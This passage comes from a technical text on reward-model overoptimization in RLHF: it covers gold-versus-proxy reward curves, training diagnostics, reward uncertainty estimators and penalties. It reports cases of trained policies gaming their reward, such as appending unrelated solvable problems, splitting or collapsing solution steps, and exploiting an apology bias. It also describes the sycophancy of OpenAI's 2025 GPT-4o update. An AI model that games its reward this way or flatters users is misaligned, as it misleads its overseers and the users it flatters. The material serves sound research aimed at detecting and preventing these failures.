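If $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$, values chosen for easy arithmetic, then $d^* = e^2 \approx 7.4$, so the gold reward peaks at a KL divergence of about 55 nats.

| KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.46 |
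| 16 | 4.0 | 0.65 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.70 |
| 200 | 14.1 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 20.0 | 0.01 |

At 16 nats the policy already has 87% of the peak reward. The turning point is hard to see because the top of the curve is very flat. If individual responses have gold scores with a standard deviation of 1, distinguishing mean gold scores of 0.74 and 0.70 at two standard errors takes nearly 5,000 responses from each checkpoint, or fewer if both checkpoints answer the same prompts. The run may therefore be well past its best point by the time a small evaluation set shows a clear decline.

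The peak is also hard to predict from the early part of a run. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.10 to 0.08 moves the peak from 55 to 245 nats and raises its height from 0.74 to 1.25, so a modest error in the fitted constants causes a large error in the predicted stopping point. The formula fails near the start, where its slope is infinite.

For best-of-$n$ sampling, the fitted curve is $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$, with its own constants. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data on up to 1,000 samples per prompt (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats).

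The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three methods that learn directly from comparisons. They judged quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to a human one. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates too, though a simple quadratic in $d$ did about as well. Many runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. Training loss and accuracy at ranking comparison pairs were only weakly related to the win rate, so neither can replace judging the model's own output.

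### What the KL penalty did

Gao and colleagues left the KL penalty out of most of their runs. When they added it, the policy reached a higher proxy reward at any given KL divergence, but not a higher gold reward. The penalty made the run settle at a lower KL divergence, so for gold reward it worked like early stopping. In the example above, a penalty that holds the policy at 16 nats gives a gold reward of 0.65, and so does stopping an unpenalised run there. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. If it holds, a developer who uses a penalty still has to find the KL divergence at which gold reward peaks.

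A KL limit chosen for one method also doesn't transfer to another. PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimize. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting either reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike.

### How much optimisation the comparisons can support

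Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

This is the bound on policy training from the previous section, without its constants.

Their experiment repeats the gold-model design at a larger scale. The gold model has 70 billion parameters, and the proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For each of 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site, they sampled 600 responses and paired them off, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on datasets ranging from 600 comparisons to the full set. They then ran best-of-$N$ sampling on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy reached at any $N$.

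For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for a line in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a line in $M$. The results were similar for the larger proxies and for a simulation of KL-penalised training that reweights the sampled responses by the exponential of their proxy scores. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, the fit explained slightly less of the variation, around 95%.

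The evidence for the exact form is weaker than these figures suggest. A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0% for the smallest proxy and did slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the labels were noisy. The data rule out fast growth but barely distinguish $\log M$ from $\sqrt{\log M}$. The experiment varied $M$ and picked the best $N$ each time, so it tests how the law depends on data but not how it depends on $K$.

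Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the budget $K$ grow in proportion to $\log(pM)$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the fraction of all responses relevant to a given prompt. A smaller budget forgoes some of the possible gain, and a larger one risks overoptimization. Nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset, so the rule can't be used on its own to calculate the budget, but it does show how the budget should change as comparisons are added. Doubling the comparisons adds $\log 2 \approx 0.7$ nats to $\log(pM)$, and ten times as many add 2.3.

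These budgets apply to best-of-$N$ sampling and its simulated variant. Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy by reinforcement learning or use human labels, and PPO uses KL divergence at a different rate. Someone running PPO or GRPO can reasonably conclude that ten times the data doesn't justify ten times the KL budget, but they have to set the budget itself by watching a held-out score.

### Reading two scores in a real run

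In practice, the labels come from people or another model, and no available scorer is guaranteed to be correct. Researchers usually rely instead on a stronger judge that is too expensive to use for training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to answer medical questions. The training reward came from GPT-4o-mini, which checked each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, they also graded answers to a separate set of medical prompts, once with GPT-4o-mini and once with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much.

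Both scores rose at first. Around step 240 the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. By step 600 the gap between them had grown from 29 points to 44. In a second experiment, on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak.

Yang and colleagues base their diagnosis on the direction of the two curves and ignore the size of the gap. A gap of 29 points may mean only that one judge is stricter. A fixed difference in strictness shifts a whole curve up or down, but it can't make one curve fall while the other rises. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that an imperfect proxy need not make true reward rise and then fall. Depending on the proxy's errors, true reward can improve throughout, decline from the first step, or decline and then recover.

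A further check is whether the proxy still ranks responses correctly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends measuring the relationship between proxy and quality before and after optimising, using the same reference. In a fine-tuning run, raters could compare a few hundred pairs of responses from the starting policy and a few hundred from the current one. If the reward model agrees with the raters on 75% of the early pairs but only 55% of the later ones, its score has lost most of its value, no matter how high the average score is.

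### Two collapses, step by step

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, give a timeline for learned reward models. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter language model into three reward models that judge mathematical solutions. Two checked each step before giving a verdict, and the third gave only a verdict. They then used each reward model to train a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO.

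With the two step-checking models, the training reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 50 to 100 steps. With the verdict-only model, the run progressed smoothly until about step 400 and then collapsed. In all three runs, accuracy on competition problems fell to nearly zero. The policy had learned to attempt the given problem and then append an unrelated problem that it could solve, and the reward models graded the appended one. One of the step-checking models had scored 67.5 on a benchmark for finding errors in mathematical solutions, ahead of GPT-4o at 61.9, so a good benchmark result did not rule out this failure.

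Strict rules on answer format stopped the appending, but other exploits appeared when Rahman and colleagues made part of the reward depend on the share of steps judged correct. The policy began splitting simple arithmetic into many small steps. Its solution to one problem grew from 19 steps at training step 80 to 39 at training step 270. When they instead divided the reward by the number of steps, the policy put its whole solution into a single step. They also used agreement among 16 sampled solutions as the reward. That run performed about as well as one trained on correct answers until about step 150, when the policy began giving the same wrong answer every time.

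The other timeline comes from Verma's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026). The reward was hand-written, so the run shows a policy exploiting a badly designed formula, not the errors of a trained network. The policy was an agent that answers questions by searching. Its reward was a score for matching the correct answer, plus a bonus for using the retrieved text, minus penalties for excessive searching, repeated queries and malformed commands. The bonus and penalties applied whether or not the answer was right.

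| Training step | What happened |
|---|---|
| 500 | Training score rising; 26.8% of held-out answers exactly correct |
| 1,000 | Training score about 0.50; held-out accuracy down to 19.9% |
| 1,302 | Collapse, with responses growing until they hit the length limit |
| 1,416 | Collapse again, after a restart with the limit doubled |

The held-out score had dropped by step 1,000, about 300 steps before the run visibly broke. At that point the agent looked efficient because it ran about one search per question and its answers mostly drew on the retrieved text. Verma first blamed the length limit, but the second collapse suggested that the reward formula was the cause.

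### What to log

Five quantities cover most of these failures.

| Quantity | How to record it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | Mean, and spread within each group of responses | A near-perfect mean early in the run, or a spread close to zero |
| Held-out score | Exact check, human raters or a stronger judge, on fixed prompts that training never uses | A fall while the proxy reward rises |
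| KL divergence | Distance from the starting policy | A sudden jump, or a steady rise with no held-out gain |
| Response length | Median length, number of steps, share of responses cut off | A large change in either direction with no held-out gain |
| Disagreement | Variance of several reward models' scores on current responses | A rise above its level on the reward model's validation data |

Only the held-out score measures quality. The other four take little enough compute to record at every step, and they can help show when an extra evaluation is worthwhile. Low disagreement is weak evidence that the reward models are right, because they can share an error.

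According to Verma, most failed runs show warning signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve breaks. The most useful sign is the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its next-token choices are. Verma suggests intervening when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps, or when the KL divergence exceeds about 0.5. These are starting values from one practitioner's runs on a few GPUs. KL limits are also hard to interpret without units, since some tools report KL per token and others per response. A divergence of 0.5 nats per token adds up to 100 nats over a 200-token response.

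Someone should also read a sample of responses at each evaluation. Any reader would have noticed the appended mathematics problems, as well as the failure in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), where a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. That paper also found that the policy's internal activations differed clearly between overoptimized and normal responses. This difference might lead to an automatic alarm, but the illustration compares only eight responses of each kind.

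The held-out score can be used during training to decide when to stop. *EvalStop* (2026) ends training after a set number of consecutive declines and keeps the best checkpoint. On synthetic training curves, the rule stopped only 1.5% of healthy runs too early, but noisy evaluations could make it much less reliable. If true quality is flat and each evaluation has independent noise, any four consecutive scores have a 1 in 24 chance of showing three declines in a row. Over 30 evaluations, this would happen about once by chance. Requiring the total fall to exceed two standard errors, or using more prompts, guards against such false alarms.

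Choosing the checkpoint with the highest held-out score introduces the same selection effect as best-of-$K$ sampling. If 30 checkpoints are equally good, the highest score overstates quality by about two standard errors on average. Scoring the chosen checkpoint again on fresh prompts removes that bias.

### What a gold model cannot show

Gao and colleagues treat the gold model as right by definition, so their experiment measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model's labels but not how far those labels depart from what people want. Human raters sometimes choose a response that only appears to do what they asked, and a reward model trained on their choices will reproduce the mistake. Gao and colleagues call leaving out such errors the main limitation of their work. They also note that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and advise caution in extrapolating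 to more capable ones.

Outside such an experiment, the gold model is another learned proxy with errors. If it shares an error with the training reward, the gold score may not show the decline in quality. Suppose responses double in length during training and their true quality falls by 0.2, but the gold model adds 0.3 for the extra length. The gold score then rises by 0.1, and the training reward rises too. Choosing a judge from a different model family, as Yang and colleagues did, makes shared errors less likely but doesn't rule them out.

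A gold judge may also make the opposite mistake and penalize a harmless change of style that develops during training. Its score would then fall although quality has not. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that diverging curves can't rule this out, so they also examined which criteria the training judge wrongly marked as met and how the responses had changed. They found signs of template-like shortcuts in both.

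In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT noticeably more eager to please, to the point of validating users' doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that most of the company's evaluations missed the problem. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. The report includes no training curves, so readers can't tell whether this run followed the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured.

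Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. No evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy, and the user trial was a poor substitute because it relied partly on the same kind of approval as the new reward signal. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update. It finished the rollout on April 25 and began reversing it three days later. In the same account, it committed to adding sycophancy tests to the launch process and to blocking launches over testers' concerns even when the metrics look good.

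## Estimating a reward model's uncertainty and checking the estimate

A held-out score can show that a run has gone wrong on average, but collecting one for every response would be impractical. Developers can compute an uncertainty estimate alongside every reward, but they need to check that it is high where errors are large before they rely on it.

### Separately trained reward models

The most direct estimator is an ensemble. A developer trains $K$ reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed, and scores each response with all of them. The mean of the scores serves as the reward, and their variance, the disagreement, serves as the uncertainty:

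$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k, \qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k - \hat\mu)^2$$

The members of an ensemble should give similar scores where the comparisons determine the reward. Elsewhere, their scores depend on random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Disagreement between members therefore estimates epistemic uncertainty, but only the part that these random choices reveal. Bootstrapping, which trains each member on a different random sample of the comparisons, adds some variation between members.

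Memory and compute grow in proportion to $K$. Five reward models of 7 billion parameters take up 70 GB at 16 bits per parameter, and all five have to score every response generated during policy training.

Small ensembles also give a noisy estimate of the variance. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) gives the relative error of this estimate as $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$, where $K$ is the number of members. The formula assumes normally distributed scores, and the error is 100% for three members, about 71% for five, 47% for ten and 32% for twenty. With five members and a true variance of 1, the estimate falls outside the range 0.12 to 2.8 about one time in twenty, and if two responses have the same true variance, there is a 10% chance that one estimate is more than six times the other.

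Noise of this size can cancel the benefit of estimating uncertainty. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, simulated a policy that chooses among a fixed set of responses using noisy rewards, and measured how often an update failed to improve the policy. The failure rate was 3.4% when the update ignored reward uncertainty and 0.8% when it used each reward's exact variance. With variances estimated from twenty, ten and five members, the rates were 1.0%, 1.3% and 2.3%. With three members the rate was 5.2%, which is worse than ignoring uncertainty.

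### Ensembles that share a backbone

Most of a reward model's parameters belong to its backbone, the language model that turns the text into an embedding, which is the list of numbers in its last internal state. To save compute, the members of an ensemble can share one backbone.

*RewardUQ* includes three such designs. The first puts 20 small networks, called heads, on top of a frozen backbone, so a single pass through the language model yields 20 scores. The heads' loss can include a penalty for moving away from their random starting weights, to keep them from converging on the same function. The second uses eight LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify the layers of a frozen network. The adapters save memory but not time, because each one produces its own embedding and needs its own pass. The third uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the embedding,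 so 20 random patterns yield 20 slightly different scores from one trained model.

Banerjee and colleagues measured how much reward models differ when their training is identical. Their ten models are linear heads on one shared backbone, with 20,480 parameters across the heads, although they describe the models as independently trained. They first fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model, Gemma-2B-IT, with a single head on about 50,000 comparisons, which took 51 hours on four GPUs. They then froze the backbone, attached nine more heads and trained all ten for another 7 hours.

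The table shows the variance of the ten scores on RewardBench, a public benchmark of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. Each score is on a scale from 1 to 20. The "raw score" columns give the variance of the better response's score, and the "difference" columns give the variance of the better response's score minus the worse response's score.

| RewardBench set | Raw score, mean variance | Difference, mean variance | Raw score, median variance | Difference, median variance |
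|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Chat-Hard | 4.95 | 0.80 | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 4.44 | 0.01 |

The raw scores make the ten heads look equally unreliable everywhere, with a typical standard deviation of about 2 points. Most of that variation is harmless, because it comes from the heads' free zero points, which cancel when policy training compares responses to the same prompt. The variance of the difference is therefore the figure that matters. It equals

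$$\mathrm{Var}(r_1 - r_2) = \mathrm{Var}(r_1) + \mathrm{Var}(r_2) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_1, r_2)$$

If the heads' scores for the two responses were unrelated, and the worse response had the same variance as the better one, the mean variance of the difference would be about 9.4 on Reasoning. The actual figure is 0.09, so about 99% of the variation cancels. On Chat, about 72% cancels, and the remaining variation can change which response a head scores higher. The median variance there is 1.38, which is a standard deviation of 1.2 points. If the average gap between two responses is 1 point, a head one standard deviation below the average gives a 46% probability that raters prefer the first response, and a head one standard deviation above gives 90%.

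A method that uses raw variance would treat a reasoning answer as more uncertain than a chat answer, even though the heads agree far more closely on how reasoning answers compare with each other. With GRPO, a simple fix is to subtract each ensemble member's mean score over the group from its scores before computing the variance across members. The term in *RewardUQ*'s training loss that pulls scores towards zero serves a similar purpose.

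Agreement among these heads is even weaker evidence of low uncertainty than agreement among separate models. The heads share an embedding, so none of their disagreement reflects uncertainty about it. They were also trained on the same batches, so they presumably differ only because of their starting weights. A linear head on fixed embeddings has a single best solution if training slightly penalizes large weights. Ten heads trained for long enough would all reach it, and their disagreement would vanish even where data are scarce.

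### Distance from the training data in the last layer

The standard reward model ends in a linear layer, so its score is $\hat r(x,y) = \phi^\top e(x,y)$, where $e$ is the embedding and $\phi$ a list of learned weights. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate uncertainty from the embedding alone, for use in a training method they call AdvPO:

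$$U = b\,\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_{j=1}^{n} e_j e_j^\top$$

Here $e_1, \dots, e_n$ are the embeddings of all the chosen and rejected responses in the training data. The small constant $\lambda$ makes $M$ invertible, and $b$ sets the overall scale. The estimate is small when the training data contain many embeddings pointing in the same direction as the new one. For example, with $\lambda = 1$ and a new embedding of length 1, $U$ is $0.1b$ if 99 training responses have exactly that embedding, and $b$ if all the training embeddings are at right angles to it.

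This method requires no further training and works with any reward model that ends in a linear layer. Developers compute $M^{-1}$ once. For embeddings of 4,096 numbers, it has about 17 million entries, which is small compared with a model that has billions of parameters. Estimating the uncertainty for each new response then takes one matrix–vector multiplication.

Zhang and colleagues derive $U$ from a bound on the gap between the proxy reward and the true reward. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network, and the bound also contains a constant that they drop when comparing responses. $U$ therefore measures only uncertainty about the weights $\phi$ and assumes that the embedding captures everything relevant to quality. If the backbone gives a new kind of bad response an embedding similar to those in the training data, $U$ will be low.

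*RewardUQ* tests a close relative, a Bayesian linear head. It starts from a normal prior over the weights and approximates their distribution after training by another normal distribution. The uncertainty is $\sqrt{e^\top H^{-1} e}$, where $H$ adds up the differences between the two embeddings in each comparison:

$$H = \lambda I + \sum_i \big(e_c^i - e_r^i\big)\big(e_c^i - e_r^i\big)^\top$$

The exact formula gives more weight to close comparisons, but *RewardUQ* omits the weights to save computation. Using differences matters because a comparison provides no information about features that both responses share. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates. In each of 100 training pairs, both responses have a first coordinate of 3, and their second coordinates are 1 and −1. Now suppose the policy writes two responses to one prompt that differ only in the first coordinate, by 1. The training comparisons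 contain no evidence about whether this change is good or bad. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate based on $H$ gives this difference an uncertainty of 1. The one based on $M$ gives it $0.024b$, because the first coordinate was large in every training response. The second estimate could therefore understate uncertainty about a feature that was present throughout the training data but never varied within a pair.

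### Quantiles with conformal calibration

The method proposed by Pan and colleagues, called UARM (Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling), predicts a range for the reward. It needs numerical ratings of single responses instead of comparisons. The reward model outputs $K+1$ quantiles, values that divide the range of likely ratings into $K$ intervals of equal probability. The median serves as the reward. For a quantile at level $\tau$, the loss on a rating $r$ and output $q$ is

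$$\rho_\tau(r - q) = \tau \max(0,\, r-q) + (1-\tau)\max(0,\, q-r)$$

At $\tau = 0.9$, an output that is too low adds nine times as much to the loss as one that is too high by the same amount. The loss is lowest when 90% of ratings for similar responses fall below the output.

A model can learn quantiles that lie too close together, so UARM corrects them with conformal calibration, which uses data held out from training to set the width of prediction intervals. For each held-out response, the developer finds the smallest number $m$ such that the shortest block of $m$ adjacent intervals between quantiles contains the actual rating. To cover 90% of ratings with 999 held-out responses, the developer takes the 900th smallest of these numbers. If $K$ is 20, this number will be about 18 when the quantiles are accurate, since each interval holds 5% of the probability, and 19 or 20 when they are too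 close together. The prediction interval for a new response is the shortest block of that many adjacent intervals, and its width is the uncertainty.

The calibration step sets one number for all responses. It corrects intervals that are too narrow overall, but the learned quantiles almost entirely determine which responses get wide intervals. A rule that gives uncertain responses less weight relies mainly on how responses rank by interval width, which the calibration step does little to improve.

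UARM takes about as much compute to run as an ordinary reward model. Unlike ensemble disagreement, the width of its intervals mainly reflects aleatoric uncertainty, the variation in ratings among responses that the model represents similarly. The loss doesn't force the quantiles apart in regions with no training data.

### Reward distributions and rating probabilities

Other reward models output a mean and a variance. *RewardUQ* describes this approach as giving each response a normally distributed reward, with a rater's choice between two responses depending on a random draw from each distribution. The noise moves predicted preferences towards 50%. A gap of 2 points between the means implies an 88% preference without noise, but only about 78% if the noise in the gap has a variance of 4. A gap of 1.25 points without noise also implies 78%, so a single pair isn't enough to distinguish a large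 gap with noise from a smaller gap without it. The model has to infer the variance from patterns across many comparisons, and the result depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. Hahami and colleagues mention models that learn more flexible distributions, including ones with several peaks, which suit responses that split raters into groups with different opinions.

These models need one pass per response. Like interval width, the variance they predict mainly describes variation in the ratings and can be small for responses unlike any in the training data. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, developers can train several such models and measure how much their predicted means differ.

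When a language model acts as the judge, its output probabilities provide an estimate without any training. Suppose a developer asks it for a rating from 1 to 10, and it assigns probability $p_k$ to the rating $k$. The mean and variance are

$$\mu = \sum_k k\,p_k, \qquad \sigma^2 = \sum_k p_k\,(k-\mu)^2$$

If a judge model assigns probabilities of 0.6 to a score of 7, 0.3 to an 8 and 0.1 to a 3, the mean score is 6.9 and the variance is 1.89, most of which comes from the small chance of a 3. This calculation takes almost no extra compute if the software exposes the probabilities. If the judge writes out its reasoning before scoring, the probabilities depend on that particular reasoning and may greatly understate the judge's uncertainty. Sampling several complete judgements captures more of the variation but takes several times as much compute.

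A narrow distribution doesn't rule out a systematic error, such as the travel-plan judge's sensitivity to the order of the travellers.

### Whether error rises with estimated uncertainty

An uncertainty estimate can be right on average and still be useless for deciding which scores to trust. For example, if a reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 overall, reporting an uncertainty of 1 for every response matches that average but leaves the responses' relative weights unchanged. A more demanding test is whether errors are larger where the estimate is larger.

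Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, ran this test on summaries of Reddit posts. They built ensembles by giving copies of one pretrained language model different random final layers and fine-tuning every layer of each copy. The models had between 117 million and 1.3 billion parameters. To know the right answers, they trained an oracle model on the full set of human comparisons and used its predictions to label the data for the ensembles. They measured the error on each comparison as the KL divergence between the ensemble's predicted preference and the oracle's.

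The rank correlation between disagreement and error was weak. It rose from 0.25 with three ensemble members to the study's highest value, 0.36, with 42. Bootstrapping made no significant difference. Yet models trained on the human labels were well calibrated. The preferences they predicted with 80% confidence were right about 80% of the time.

The correlation alone can make the estimate look worse than it is, because an uncertain score can be right by luck. Suppose errors are normally distributed and their true standard deviations typically differ from the median by a factor of about 1.6. Even the exact standard deviations would then have a rank correlation of only about 0.4 with the size of the errors. If the typical factor were 2.7, the correlation would be about 0.65. A correlation of 0.36 may be close to the maximum or well below it, depending on how much the standard deviations vary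 between comparisons.

Gleave and Irving also tested the estimate by using it to choose training data. They trained a reward model on 4,096 comparisons, choosing each from 16 candidates as the one on which the ensemble members' predictions differed most. This model was no more accurate than one trained on random comparisons. They suspect that members fine-tuned from the same language model are too similar, and suggest pretraining several language models instead. Extrapolating from their results, they also think ensembles with thousands of members might work.

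*RewardUQ* compares four estimators: the 20 small heads, the eight adapters, dropout and the Bayesian linear head. It tests them on backbones of up to 32 billion parameters, but tests the adapters and dropout only on backbones of up to 4 billion. Each method produces an interval around every score, and a prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. A good estimator makes many confident predictions that are right and few that are wrong.

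Combining these two counts takes some care. Suppose two models each rank 100 of 110 pairs correctly. The first is confident about 40 of its correct predictions and 2 of its wrong ones. The second is confident about 48 correct predictions and all 10 wrong ones. Subtracting confident errors from confident successes gives 38 in both cases, although the second model's confidence never warned of a mistake. *RewardUQ* uses this score instead:

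$$\frac{CT}{T + 0.2F} - \frac{CF}{F + 0.2T}$$

Here $T$ and $F$ are the numbers of true and false predictions, and $CT$ and $CF$ are the numbers of confident ones among them. The two models score 0.33 and 0.14.

The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings but fell behind the 20 small heads when the training data came from UltraFeedback, a large set of AI-labelled comparisons. The choice of backbone mattered more than the choice of estimator. Both methods with a frozen backbone did much better when it came from a model already fine-tuned on about 26 million comparisons than when it came from a general language model. With a general backbone, the adapters and dropout did better because they adjust the whole network. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

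Calibration differed less between the methods. The average gap between predicted and actual preference rates was usually below 10 percentage points. *RewardUQ* also measures how far actual rates fall outside the predicted bounds. This error was typically below 4 points but rose sharply for the 20 heads on a general 32-billion-parameter backbone. A method can easily keep this error low by predicting wide bounds, since no rate can fall outside 0% to 100%. All these results come from fixed benchmark responses, not from a policy trained against the reward model.

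Pan and colleagues use a simpler test. They rank test responses by estimated uncertainty, keep the half with the lowest uncertainty, and measure how well the predicted rewards match the actual ratings in that half. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain. The first row uses a random half.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
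| Random half | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Dropout | 0.369 | 0.607 | 0.863 |
| Ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Best other method | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
| UARM | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

UARM ranked first on all three datasets, though narrowly on two. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where the ratings measure the severity of harm, UARM's mean squared error was 0.013, compared with 0.042 for the next best method.

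Each method supplies both the predictions and the uncertainty estimates, so the test measures the quality of the two together. A more accurate reward model would do better even if it ranked responses by uncertainty at random. The error also depends on how varied the ratings of the selected responses are. On UltraFeedback, the ensemble's squared error fell from 1.48 on a random half of the responses to 0.47 on its confident half, but the reported figures imply that the variance of the ratings also fell, from about 3.4 to 1.3. The ensemble had mostly selected responses whose ratings were close together, and its $R^2$ improved only from 0.563 to 0.632. A fairer comparison would give every method the same predictions and vary only the uncertainty ranking.

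### Testing on responses the policy writes

Zhang and colleagues tested their estimator on responses saved every 10 steps while they trained a policy with PPO against a 7-billion-parameter proxy reward model. A 13-billion-parameter gold reward model supplied the labels for the proxy. On both of their datasets, dialogues and Reddit summaries, the last-layer estimate increased with the gap between proxy and gold rewards. The estimate from an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models, chosen to roughly match the proxy's total size, did not increase steadily with the gap on the summaries, and using five models didn't help.

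This is better evidence for policy training than a benchmark result, but the uncertainty and the gap both rise during the run, so they would be correlated even if the estimate measured only the policy's distance from its starting point. The KL penalty already penalizes that distance. An estimator adds information if it identifies the less reliable scores among responses from the same checkpoint, preferably responses to the same prompt.

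Testing on late responses matters even for methods with a guarantee. Conformal calibration guarantees that the interval contains the actual rating at least 90% of the time, or at whatever rate the developer has chosen. This guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the new response and the calibration responses are equally probable in any order, as if all were drawn from one pool. The new response is then equally likely to have any rank among them, so the cut-off at the 900th of 999 covers it with a probability of at least 90%.

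Policy training breaks this condition in two ways. First, the policy starts to write responses unlike those in the calibration set, and the reward model may make larger errors on them. Suppose errors on calibration responses have a variance of 0.25, so an interval of 0.82 points on either side of the score covers 90% of them. If the variance on new responses is 4 and the interval stays the same, coverage falls to 32%. The interval may widen on unfamiliar text, but calibration doesn't ensure that it will.

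Second, training favours high scores. The basic guarantee holds only on average across responses, and high-scoring responses are more likely to have errors in their favour. In the earlier example, where true reward and error both have a variance of 1, an interval of 1.64 on either side of the score contains the true reward for 90% of all responses but for only about 69% of those that score highest out of 16. Coverage drops this way even if the policy writes nothing unfamiliar. Pan and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee, under which coverage approaches 90% for nearly every individual response, so selecting high scores would reduce it much less. This guarantee holds only as the calibration set grows without limit and the learned quantiles approach the true ones. It also still assumes that new responses come from the same source as the calibration data.

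Weighted conformal prediction, one of the methods Pan and colleagues compare with UARM, allows for such a shift. It gives more weight to calibration responses that the new source is more likely to produce. Once a policy has moved 10 nats from the source of the calibration data, this method would require on the order of $e^{10}$, or 22,000, calibration responses, and the number grows exponentially with the distance. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe shift could make UARM less reliable, and leave recalibration during training and broader tests of policy training to future work.

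The most direct check for now is to collect new judgements late in a run. A developer can take pairs of responses to the same prompt from a recent checkpoint, have raters or a stronger judge choose between them, and sort the pairs by the estimated uncertainty of the score difference. If the estimate works, the reward model should agree with the judges less often on the more uncertain pairs. Judges can disagree with even an accurate reward model when two responses are close in quality, so the comparison should be between pairs with similar score gaps. It also needs a fair number of pairs. An agreement rate of 75% has a standard error of 4.3 percentage points with 100 pairs in a group, and 2.2 with 400. The developer can then repeat the check, sorting the pairs by a quantity that is already available, such as response length or the log-probability ratio between the current policy and the starting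 one, to see whether the estimator is worth the extra computation.

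## Subtracting a penalty for uncertain rewards

A developer who has an uncertainty estimate for each score can lower the uncertain scores before the policy update without changing the update rule. A response then gets a high reward only if its score is both high and fairly certain.

### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the scores $r_1, \dots, r_K$ of an ensemble into one reward:

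$$R_{\text{mean}} = \hat\mu, \qquad R_{\min} = \min_k r_k, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = \hat\mu - \lambda\,\hat\sigma^2$$

Many papers call the second rule worst-case optimization (WCO) and the third uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO), although the third subtracts the uncertainty rather than dividing by it.

Taking the mean reduces errors that the members make independently, but one member that badly overrates a response still raises the reward. With the minimum, the reward is too high only if every member overrates the response. The minimum has no coefficient to tune, but its penalty grows with the size of the ensemble. If the scores are normally distributed, the lowest of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of five 1.16, and the lowest of twenty 1.87. The developer sets the strength of the variance penalty through $\lambda$.

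Suppose five reward models score two responses to the same prompt. Response A gets 6.0, 6.2, 5.8, 6.1 and 5.9, and response B gets 9, 9, 8, 9 and 2. B has the higher mean, but its variance is 9.3, compared with 0.025 for A.

| Rule | Reward for A | Reward for B | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.00 | 7.40 | B |
| Variance penalty, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 6.00 | 6.47 | B |
| Variance penalty, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 5.99 | 2.75 | A |
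| Minimum | 5.80 | 2.00 | A |

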